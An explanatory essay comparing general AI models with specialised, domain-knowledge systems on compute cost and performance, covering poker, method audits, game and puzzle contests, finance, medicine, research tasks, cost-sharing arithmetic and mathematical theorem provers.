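In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI put its program's training at about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, so this is about 7 × 10^22 operations. If each of Pluribus's cores performed 70 billion operations per second, which is a generous assumption, its training used about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/20,000 as many. Fortune (2019) reports that the Dota 2 program trained on more than 128,000 cores, which would complete Pluribus's 12,400 core hours in six minutes. AlphaStar trained 12 agents for 44 days with 32 TPUs each, or about 46 TPU-years.

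Part of the saving came from better algorithms. Libratus, which also used poker abstractions, gives some idea of how much. Brown puts its training at 3 million core hours, about 240 times as much as Pluribus needed for a game with more players. (Fortune gives about 15 million, which would make the ratio 1,200.) The developers estimate that depth-limited search cut the computing resources and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude, and that skipping obviously bad actions doubled the speed of training. They didn't measure these effects separately because the necessary matches would have cost too much. The estimates also compare Pluribus with older poker methods, so they don't show how much of the gap with OpenAI Five came from better algorithms.

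The developers have described the role of poker knowledge in different ways. Facebook AI wrote that the techniques "are not specific to poker and need not require any expert domain knowledge", and Brown and Sandholm had called the methods behind Libratus "application-independent" in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. But Brown wrote in his thesis slides that abstraction "requires extensive domain knowledge" and is hard to extend to other games. In the Imbue podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he described using extra computation during play in poker and Go as "always relatively domain specific". These statements mostly concern different parts of the program. Regret minimisation works for many games, but people chose Pluribus's raise sizes by hand, after seeing which ones earlier versions used, and designed the card features that determined the buckets.

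ReBeL, a later program introduced in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), used much less of this knowledge. It learns to judge poker situations with a neural network trained through self-play, though it still relied on knowledge of typical bets to limit itself to nine actions. In the two-player game, it beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 69). It used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its training data, whereas Pluribus had used a single server. This suggests that poker knowledge saves a lot of compute, but the two programs played different games and differed in many other ways.

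Poker is also a smaller problem than one would expect from its 10^161 decision points. Betting $201 is almost the same as betting $200, so a program can ignore most of those points with little loss. A hand ends after a few decisions, and a computer can simulate one almost instantly. A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, with thousands of possible actions at each, and every training game has to run on the video game's own software. The two larger programs also used domain knowledge. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and OpenAI's engineers designed rewards for intermediate achievements.

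The difference in problem size probably explains most of the gap in computation between Pluribus and the video-game programs, though nobody has tested this. Algorithms made Pluribus possible, and poker knowledge made its simplification of the game work. KataGo's roughly fifty-fold saving in computation in Go is a better guide to the value of improved technique on a fixed problem than the 20,000-fold difference between poker and Dota 2.

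Pluribus may also have held up better against experienced opponents than the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat those programs as they gained experience against them, and suggest that this is because the programs' training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus had no such guarantee with six players either, but its results showed no decline over the 12 days of its main match.

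### A test for neglect

A cheap success doesn't always mean that researchers had overlooked something. A simple test is to compare three dates: when someone published the technique, when an ordinary research group could afford the compute, and when someone solved the problem. If the first two came years before the third, the technique was neglected from the later of those two dates until the problem was solved.

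Pluribus easily meets the condition on compute. If the price of computing halved every two years, its $144 training run would have cost about $9,000 in 2007, when Zinkevich and colleagues published their method. A single machine with enough memory would have been harder to find, but a supercomputing centre could have supplied the equivalent.

Pluribus does not meet the condition on technique, because poker researchers had not overlooked regret minimisation. Every competitive hold'em program for at least six years before Pluribus had used some form of it. Researchers lacked a computationally practical way to look ahead when players hide information. Brown, Sandholm and a colleague published a two-player version in 2018, and Pluribus extended it to six players a year later. According to Facebook AI, the earlier techniques could not have handled six-player poker even with 10,000 times as much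 compute. Someone who had searched the literature in 2015 for an old method to revive would have found regret minimisation but probably failed with it.

The problem may still have been neglected. In gwern's collection, Brown says that AI researchers concentrated on chess and Go, and that hidden information was "kind of neglected by the AI community". Expectations were also low. A 2015 lecture at Swarthmore College listed multiplayer no-limit hold'em among the games in which computers were worse than many amateurs. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Sandholm says he never imagined reaching this result in his lifetime. In the same article, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved, describes earlier evidence that two-player techniques worked fairly well with three players. More people might have found the search method sooner, but the test can't establish this, because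 nobody can know when they would have thought of it.

### Giving old methods a fair trial

Audits provide clearer cases of neglect. In an audit, researchers tune an old method as carefully as its newer rivals and compare them under the same conditions. Tuning means choosing the settings that are not learned during training, such as the size of each learning step.

In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues retested the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, as a language model alongside two newer designs. They gave all three the same size limits and used the same automatic procedure to choose their settings. On a standard collection of news text, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower means better prediction). The published results for the newer designs at a similar size were 65.4 and 64.0. The LSTM had needed better settings and modern regularisation, which stops a network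 from memorising its training data.

Mario Lucic and colleagues tested seven kinds of generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each kind on each of four data sets, and the full study took nearly seven years of graphics-processor time. No variant consistently beat the original version from 2014. The ranking also depended on how many combinations the researchers tried, so a new method could appear better just because its inventors had tuned it for longer.

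An old method can also need much less computation than newer ones. In 2018, Horia Mania and colleagues tested random search, a type of method that dates from the 1960s, on simulated walking robots. Their program made small random changes to a controller, tried each change in both directions, and moved towards those that earned more reward. The controllers were linear, so they only multiplied the robot's sensor readings by learned weights and added the results. The method needed about as much simulated experience as the best reinforcement learning methods and at least 15 times less computation. Because the runs took so little computation, the researchers could repeat them with hundreds of random starting points, where earlier studies had often used only a handful, and they found that results varied widely.

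In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and succeeded with only seven, using reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did better but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

In most of these cases the neglected technique was at least as general as its rivals. Random search requires fewer assumptions about a problem than most reinforcement learning, and the LSTM works on any kind of sequence. Two further audits compare general and specialised methods more directly. Michal Nauman and colleagues (2024) built more than 60 reinforcement learning programs from different combinations of published improvements and tested them on 14 simulated control tasks. General regularisation, such as keeping the signals inside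 a network within a steady range, usually helped more than remedies designed for reinforcement learning. With the right combination of improvements, a standard method from 2018 could control a simulated dog, which had mostly required programs that learn a model of their surroundings.

The other audit concerns games with hidden information, the field that produced Pluribus. Researchers had long believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in these games because the players keep adapting to each other and their strategies cycle without settling. So they developed special methods based on game theory, including neural versions of regret minimisation. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared four of these methods with three general policy gradient methods, including PPO, a standard algorithm from 2017. Policy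 gradient methods make an action more likely when it leads to a better result than expected.

The researchers used five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings per game, running each three times, and then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs. They measured exploitability, the average amount that a perfect opponent could win. None of the special methods outperformed the general ones, and most did clearly worse.

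This case looks much stronger than Pluribus by the test for neglect. PPO was eight years old, and the runs averaged about 49 processor hours each, or 345,000 in total. But one important setting, which controls how randomly the program plays, came from a 2023 study of the same kind of game. Without that setting, the general methods might have looked as poor as before. The period of neglect is two years instead of eight if it is counted from that study. The general methods also started from this setting, which may have given them an advantage over the other methods.

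The audit tested neural methods that learn from sampled play, whereas Pluribus stores its regrets in a large table and searches during the game, so the result should not be read as a victory over Pluribus. Rudolph and colleagues even used a table-based form of regret minimisation to compute near-perfect opponents for their comparison. They warn that four of the five games are similar, that dozens of variants remain untested, and that longer training could change the ranking.

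Retests sometimes find that newer methods still have an advantage. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues retested ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a language model's weights during training. Developers of new optimisers had claimed that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. With AdamW and the new optimisers all carefully tuned, the best new ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

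A neglected technique can take little compute to run once someone knows the right settings, but finding those settings can take a lot. In the game audit, choosing the settings for one method in one game took 150 runs, or about 7,400 processor hours, more than half of what Pluribus used for training.

### Failures that nobody reports

A researcher who tries an old method on a hard problem and fails usually has little to publish. Suppose that 5 percent of such attempts succeed, and that researchers report every success but only a tenth of the failures. About a third of the published attempts would then be successes. These rates are invented, but even mild selection makes the narrow route look far more reliable than it is. The same problem affects attempts to scale up a general method, although a failure that cost millions of dollars is harder to hide.

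The audits are also subject to selection bias, because researchers tend to retest a field when they already suspect that its comparisons are weak, and a finding that the new methods deserve their reputation attracts less attention. The original papers have the opposite bias, in favor of new methods. Rudolph and colleagues point to "structural disincentives to reporting strong results for baselines", since a strong old method makes a new one look less impressive. The bias in the original papers can leave a good old technique unnoticed for years, and the bias in the audits can then make such cases seem more common than they are.

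The study of recommendation systems is more informative than most because it began with a defined set of 18 papers and reported the result for each, including the 11 that its researchers could not reproduce. Nobody has done the same for low-budget attempts on unsolved problems. Researchers would have to choose the problems in advance, give each the same modest budget, and publish the failures along with the successes.

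## Contests and benchmarks between specialised systems and general models

Contests avoid some of the bias in published success stories, because the organisers fix the problem and the rules in advance and rank the losers along with the winners. Some contests also limit how much computation or practice each entrant can use, which makes it easier to see how much built-in knowledge helps.

### Minecraft and NetHack

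In the 2019 MineRL competition, teams had to train a program to obtain a diamond in Minecraft with limited compute, limited practice and a fixed set of recordings of human players. No team succeeded, though one reached the last milestone before the diamond, an iron pickaxe. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the organisers' retrospective in the Alignment Newsletter, the top nine teams all restricted their programs to a subset of the available actions, and the top four also let them choose longer routines as single steps. The second-placed team learned only from the recordings and scored 42.41 points, while the eighth-placed team learned only by trial and error and scored 8.25. The teams differed in other ways too, so the fivefold gap can't be attributed to the recordings alone. But with so little practice allowed, human knowledge clearly helped. VPT and DreamerV3, which later obtained diamonds,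 didn't have to work within these limits.

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a much longer game. The player descends through about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and brings it back to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player who dies has to start over. Entrants in a 2021 contest could train a program or write one by hand. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. The organisers limited evaluation time. In the final phase, evaluation covered 4,096 games over a day.

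The winner, AutoAscend, switched between strategies that could interrupt one another. For example, it stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting to heal in an emergency. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions with a formula and took the best. Three rules about food also improved its results significantly. It ate fresh, safe corpses, otherwise ate carried rations when hungry, and prayed when fainting, but at most once in 500 turns. A learning program would have to discover such rules from games in which starvation comes thousands of moves after the mistake that caused it.

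AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays NetHack, had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the contest's track for neural networks. That entry was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports a gap of more than four times, probably because it compares AutoAscend with purely neural programs. For that paper, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus recorded which strategy AutoAscend was following as it played and trained networks on the recordings. Their best network beat earlier neural programs by 127 percent when it learned only from recordings, but scaling alone did not close the gap with the best hand-written programs. Neither approach came close to solving the game. AutoAscend's median was 5,300 points, just above a beginner's score, while people who win average almost 7 million.

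Language models now play NetHack too, and have already learned much about it from their training text. A benchmark called BALROG scores a game by how often people who got equally far went on to win. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the best of five games by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.6 percent. When they gave the older GPT-5.6 a complete log of its play, which it could search with its own code, its best first game scored 25.7 percent. Over five successive games with the log kept between them, its best score averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent without the log. These scores are for the best of several games, so typical scores are lower. The 2021 contest used a different scale, so the scores don't show whether current models play better than AutoAscend.

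Hand-written knowledge can still help such models a lot. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues wrote a library of 78 NetHack skills, such as exploring a level, fighting, or leaving a shop. They tested 14 language models, of which GPT-5 was the strongest. Each model played with single keystrokes, with the skills, or with both.

| Average over 14 models | Keystrokes only | Both | Skills only |
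|---|---|---|---|
| Progress score | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills cut the cost by 86 percent because one decision by the model can trigger many keystrokes. In this test, the relative advantage generally grew with model size, even though one would expect stronger models to need less help. For the Llama family, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 at 3 billion parameters and by 3.0 at 70 billion. The skills also sped up reinforcement learning. Over the same number of training updates, models with skills gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels as models without them, but they also saw more of the game because each decision covered more moves.

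### Program search, tiny networks and general models on ARC puzzles

François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, tests how well a system copes with rules it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy.

Hand-built program search won the first large contest, in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind wrote a collection of grid transformations, such as cutting out an object or completing a pattern, and had a computer search for short combinations that reproduced the examples. The program solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, while the language model GPT-3 solved none. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt kept the search but replaced the hand-written transformations with a general model. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs per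 puzzle, and Greenblatt's software selected among those that gave the right output for the examples. This method solved about half of a public test set.

At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on a less exposed test set. With 172 times as much inference compute, it scored 87.5 percent, roughly halving its failure rate. OpenAI had trained the model on many of the public practice puzzles, so even this result relied on some preparation for ARC.

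*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, describes a specialised recursive network with 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle for up to 16 rounds. Training rewards a correct draft after every round. The network solved about 45 percent of the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 on which the released version of o3 scored 3 percent.

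The network is small, but it needed preparation specific to these puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, made by recolouring, rotating and reflecting the grids. This builds in the knowledge that such changes don't affect the rule. The training also included the worked examples from the test puzzles. The network therefore needs more training before it can attempt a new set of puzzles, whereas a language model can attempt them straight away.

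Small models led on ARC-AGI-2 only briefly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, that Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 contest, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic puzzles, had scored 24 percent. But contest entries had to run offline on modest hardware, so these scores compare the best available performance, not performance at equal cost.

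### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15, where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is the number a fairly good human took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

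In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 percent on an adapted setup, at a cost of $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

The September adaptation changed the model's memory. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so it can build on earlier work. This general feature contains no knowledge of the games, yet it raised the score by 37 points and lowered the cost. Fox and colleagues note that the reference programs at launch had access to only the last three to five boards, so better memory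 may also explain part of the rise since March.

Fox and colleagues compared their searchable log with more elaborate scaffolds on the 25 public games. With GPT-5.5, a plain coding agent scored 24.0 percent, the same agent with the log scored 41.2 percent, and a rival scaffold called WorldModeler scored 45.1 percent. WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many tokens as the log. Its prompt has about 600 lines, compared with about 30 for the log, and contains instructions to write and maintain a simulator of each game. Models with the log sometimes wrote simulators without being told to.

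With Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, the more elaborate scaffold again scored slightly higher but cost much more. Taking the better of two attempts at each game, the log scored 82.1 percent, while Schema, a scaffold with twelve custom tools, scored 84.4 percent using 4.2 times as many tokens. When Fable 5 could take more actions, the log's score rose to 97.4 percent at a cost of at least $1,750, and Schema's rose to 99.0 percent at a cost of at least $6,447. Fable 5 was released after the public games, so its training data may have included them. This would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between scaffolds.

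Contestants using much smaller models reported similar results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winners of a round that ended in June. The first-placed team, Tufa Labs, let a model with 27 billion parameters write and run its own Python code, and found that the model did worse with hand-crafted tools. The third-placed entrant had built a system to generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but scored best with that whole system switched off. The second-placed entry, however, kept some hand-written rules about where to click. These are the contestants' own observations from a few runs, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons by Fox and colleagues.

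Hand-written tools helped a lot in NetHack but little in the ARC games. One likely reason is that the NetHack skills carry out long, routine sequences of moves that the model would otherwise have to choose one at a time. The ARC scaffolds mostly prescribe a way of working, such as building a simulator, which a strong model can now devise for itself. The ARC games are also new to the people who write the scaffolds, so the scaffolds can't include the kind of detailed knowledge found in the NetHack library.

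### Programming contests

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, in which o3 without hand-made strategies outscored o1-ioi with them on olympiad problems, also tested the models on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their contest results. The general model o1 had a rating of 1,673, and further training on programming raised it to 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests in the problem statement raised the rating to 2,092, and the full set of hand-made strategies raised it to 2,214. The later o3 reached 2,724 without them. Most of the gain from the strategies came from the simplest one, filtering by sample tests, which any programmer would use, and the move to o3 added more than all the strategies combined.

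The hand-made strategies used at the olympiad were for choosing which of o1-ioi's programs to submit. When OpenAI allowed the model 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, its score rose from 213 to 362, just above the gold threshold. The model had already written gold-level programs, but the strategies couldn't pick them out within 50 submissions.

In 2026 an OpenAI system beat the human finalists in a leading contest on the Japanese site AtCoder, solving five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness for using more compute during the contest. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, won an AtCoder optimisation contest, where the aim is to find the best possible solution in the time allowed, with a more elaborate system, an agent that coordinates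 several frontier models. The agent finished ahead of 804 people and used $1,300 of compute. Nobody ran the same models in that contest without the agent, so the result doesn't show how much the coordination contributed.

### Finance and medicine

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a roughly equal mixture of financial and general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4, a general model. On questions that require calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 answered 76 percent correctly and BloombergGPT 43 percent. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of companies and people. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at roughly a hundred times BloombergGPT's, so the result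 is what Sutton would predict. Nobody trained a model of GPT-4's size with a similar share of financial text, so the comparison doesn't show that such text was useless.

In medicine, better prompting helped a general model outscore a specialised one. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had further training on medical questions, scored 86.5 percent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In late 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used a procedure called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score on the same questions from about 82 percent to 90.2, without changing the model. For each question, Medprompt finds similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. The procedure also works in other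 subjects, although it needs practice questions from each.

A year later Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 96 percent without Medprompt, and that adding worked examples to the prompt tended to lower its score. In less than two years, a general model with a scaffold had outscored the specialised model, and a newer general model had outscored both without one. Exam questions are a narrow test of medical ability, though, and the newest model used more compute to answer each one.

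In a fairer test of medical training in 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. The medical versions were clearly better in only about 12 percent of comparisons and clearly worse in 38 percent. The models in each pair had the same size and original training, so scale can't explain the result. It suggests that much of the reported advantage of medical models came from prompts that suited them. The general models may also have already learned most of what the medical text contained.

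### Research tasks, desktop software and forecasting

In scientific research, the specialised system can be a method that experts designed for one problem. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 tasks built from papers in Nature journals, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. Coding agents received the data and the goal but not the published method. Each agent had four hours, at most one graphics processor and no web access. Its score was the relative difference between its result and the published one.

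The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8 percent of the tasks and beat it by more than 10 percent on 17.8 percent. This is a respectable result for four hours' work, especially since the original methods may have taken months to develop. But the agents could submit solutions repeatedly and see their scores on the hidden test data, an advantage researchers don't normally have. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so current agents would probably score higher.

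The agents succeeded most often by turning the scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction task, which accounted for 45.5 percent of successes, compared with 8.3 percent for alternatives that relied on scientific reasoning. When an agent chose the same broad family of methods as the paper, it matched the published result in 37.7 percent of runs, compared with 29.6 percent otherwise. This suggests that the experts' choice of method had some value, although agents may also have chosen the paper's family more often on easier tasks.

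Knowing the expert method was often not enough to match the published result. To check the tasks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to follow their methods. The model came within 5 percent of the published result, or did better, on 30 of the 90 tasks. It had fully matched the published result on 33 tasks when it chose its own methods. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to the limited resources and the model's abilities. Some specialised methods may need more than the allotted four hours on one processor, or more careful work than the model could do.

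Small models that operate desktop software offer a more direct comparison with general ones. In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) specialised an 8-billion-parameter model separately for each of eight applications. A stronger teacher model attempted the same tasks as the small model, and the training pipeline collected those that only the teacher completed. It then generated similar tasks and trained the small model to prefer the teacher's actions at the steps where the two had differed.

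| Model | Average success | Gimp (image editor) | Calc (spreadsheet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before specialisation | 50.7% | 66.2% | 28.1% |
| Small model after specialisation | 62.2% | 82.1% | 41.1% |
| Teacher, 32 billion parameters | 63.8% | 76.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 76.7% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (general) | 79.5% | 73.1% | 80.9% |

After specialisation, the small model performed almost as well as its teacher, which is four times as large. It beat both large general models only on Gimp and remained far behind them on the spreadsheet application. The content of the training data mattered more than its quantity. On four of the applications, data aimed at the model's weaknesses raised its average score from 40.7 to 55.2 percent, while a large collection of human-checked recordings raised it only to 47.9 percent.

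Specialised models may keep their lead in forecasting. *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single network design can be best for weather, share prices and electricity demand, because each depends on different outside information, such as the shape of the land or the day's news, which a general design leaves out. Historical records are also short. In one standard collection, four of ten fields have no more than 2,500 points in time. Ma, Shi and colleagues calculate that the error in learning the underlying process shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the length of the record. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as much data, which for monthly economic figures can mean waiting decades.

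Ma and colleagues make a strong argument against relying on compute alone, but their supporting evidence is weaker. They list contest winners and leading papers that used hand-made features or designs from their own field. The list shows what experts choose, but it does not show that a general model would have lost under equal conditions. They also point out that old statistical methods often match newer neural networks, but those methods are themselves general, so this supports simplicity more than specialisation. In its developers' tests, Google's TimesFM, a general forecaster trained on many kinds of series, performed nearly as well as models trained separately on each data set. Ma and colleagues propose combining the two routes by having a language model examine each new problem and choose a specialised forecaster for it.

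### Domain work inside general models

In most of these comparisons, "general" describes how people can use a model, not how its developers made it. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that progress became piecemeal once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model in one programming language or one area of healthcare or finance, they find or generate a lot of text on the subject, remove duplicates and poor passages, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

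If Ng is right, a general model's victory over BloombergGPT or Med-PaLM 2 is partly a victory of one collection of domain knowledge over another. But developers can't prepare data for a problem they have never seen, so new games test how far the prepared skills carry over. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write a program that plays an unpublished dungeon game. The agents got a description and an interface, and could experiment for as long as they liked. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote cleared 97.9 percent of the test dungeons, compared with 39.0 percent for those from the older Claude Opus 4.8.

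The models' skill at writing and testing programs carried over to a game that no one had prepared them for. Agents needed to experiment to do well; when they had to write the program in one go, even the best averaged no more than 27 percent. Because programming is one of the skills that developers train most heavily, the result fits Ng's description of models as general within limits and provides little evidence about subjects that have received less attention.

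### Sharing the training bill

Whether a general or a specialised model costs less depends on how many tasks share the general model's training bill. Suppose that training a general model costs $1 billion and running it costs 2 cents per use. A small model for one task costs $50,000 to build, including people's time, and a tenth of a cent per use. If the training bill is divided equally among *m* tasks and each task comes up *n* times, the costs per task are

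general: $1 billion/*m* + *n* × $0.02

specialised: $50,000 + *n* × $0.001.

All of these numbers are illustrations.

| Uses of the task | Small model, total | General model, running cost only | Tasks needed to share the training bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50,100 | $2,000 | about 21,000 |
| 1 million | $51,000 | $20,000 | about 32,000 |
| 3 million | $53,000 | $60,000 | no number is enough |

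For a task that comes up 100,000 times, the general model is cheaper if at least 21,000 such tasks share its training cost. If a task comes up more than about 2.6 million times, the small model is cheaper however many tasks share that cost. Sharing doesn't reduce the general model's running cost, and by that point the small model has saved enough on running costs to cover its development.

A customer sees only the price, which may include some of the cost of training. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), so a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 4.5 cents. At that price, the small model in the example pays for itself after about 1.1 million uses.

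This assumes that both models do the job equally well. In the desktop tests, Kimi K2.6 succeeded about 80 percent of the time and the specialised small model 62 percent. If a failure costs a dollar to fix, the difference adds about 17 cents to the average cost of using the small model, nearly four times the 4.4 cents it saves. The small model's development cost also omits its share of earlier training costs, since Kim and colleagues started from a model that others had already trained to use computers and used a larger one as its teacher.

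General models are also making specialised programs cheaper to build. In Huang and Xiao's dungeon game, a session to write a program cost $14.85 at list prices with GPT-6 Astra and $72.80 with Fable 5, and the finished program plays without calling a model. The language models that Cupiał and colleagues tested cost 59 cents per game of NetHack, even with the skill library. If playing the dungeon game directly cost the same, GPT-6 Astra's program would pay for itself after about 25 games. But in another session, GPT-5.6 spent about 190 hours writing a program for the strategy game Civilization that won none of its 16 test games.

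## Mathematical problems solved by general and specialised systems

Research mathematics, which was beyond AI for decades, is a good field for comparing general methods with domain-specific techniques. An open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have copied one from its training text. A computer can also check a finished proof line by line, which makes the result less open to dispute than a benchmark score.

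The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to check a complicated new proof. People still have to make sure that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, as Yates (2026) also notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

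Without such a check, language models have often produced confident but wrong answers. In early 2026, mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten research problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct, according to The Sociable, a technology news site.

### Specialised systems for olympiad problems

In 2024 Trieu Trinh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented AlphaGeometry, a system for the geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules of geometry and algebra to list everything that follows from the diagram. This often fails to produce a proof, because the proof needs a point or line that isn't in the problem. A small language model then suggests one, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle with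 two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two matching halves.

The language model learned only from computer-generated proofs. The engine deduced facts about roughly a billion random diagrams and traced each fact back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that the fact itself didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million training examples, about 9 million of which contained such constructions.

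| Method | Olympiad problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry with a fifth of its training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Wu's method with older deduction methods | 21 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry | 27 |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while an average gold medallist would solve about 26. Its symbolic deduction engine could solve more than half of those 25 without the language model. Adding the language model's suggested constructions solved more problems than adding constructions from hand-written rules. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 candidate constructions at each stage of the search instead of 512, so most of its performance didn't depend on a large amount of inference compute.

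The last two rows come from a retest by Shiven Sinha and colleagues, also in 2024. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and eliminates the unknowns one by one. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with 10 problems, but the retest found it solved 15. Combined with older deduction methods, it solved 21, in at most five minutes each on a laptop without a graphics processor. The result easily passes the test for neglect, since both the method and the hardware had existed for years. The combination still solved fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, and Wu's method is no use outside geometry.

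AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of mathematics by applying AlphaZero's combination of self-improvement and tree search to Lean. Each position is a list of statements left to prove, and each move is a tactic, a line of Lean code that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. Lean rejects invalid moves. When a tactic splits a statement in two, both parts must be proved, so the search scores the position by the harder one.

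Go programs can generate their own training data by playing, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove. AlphaProof's developers therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from any statement it could prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations, trained on them, and then returned to the original.

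At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The geometry problem then took 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

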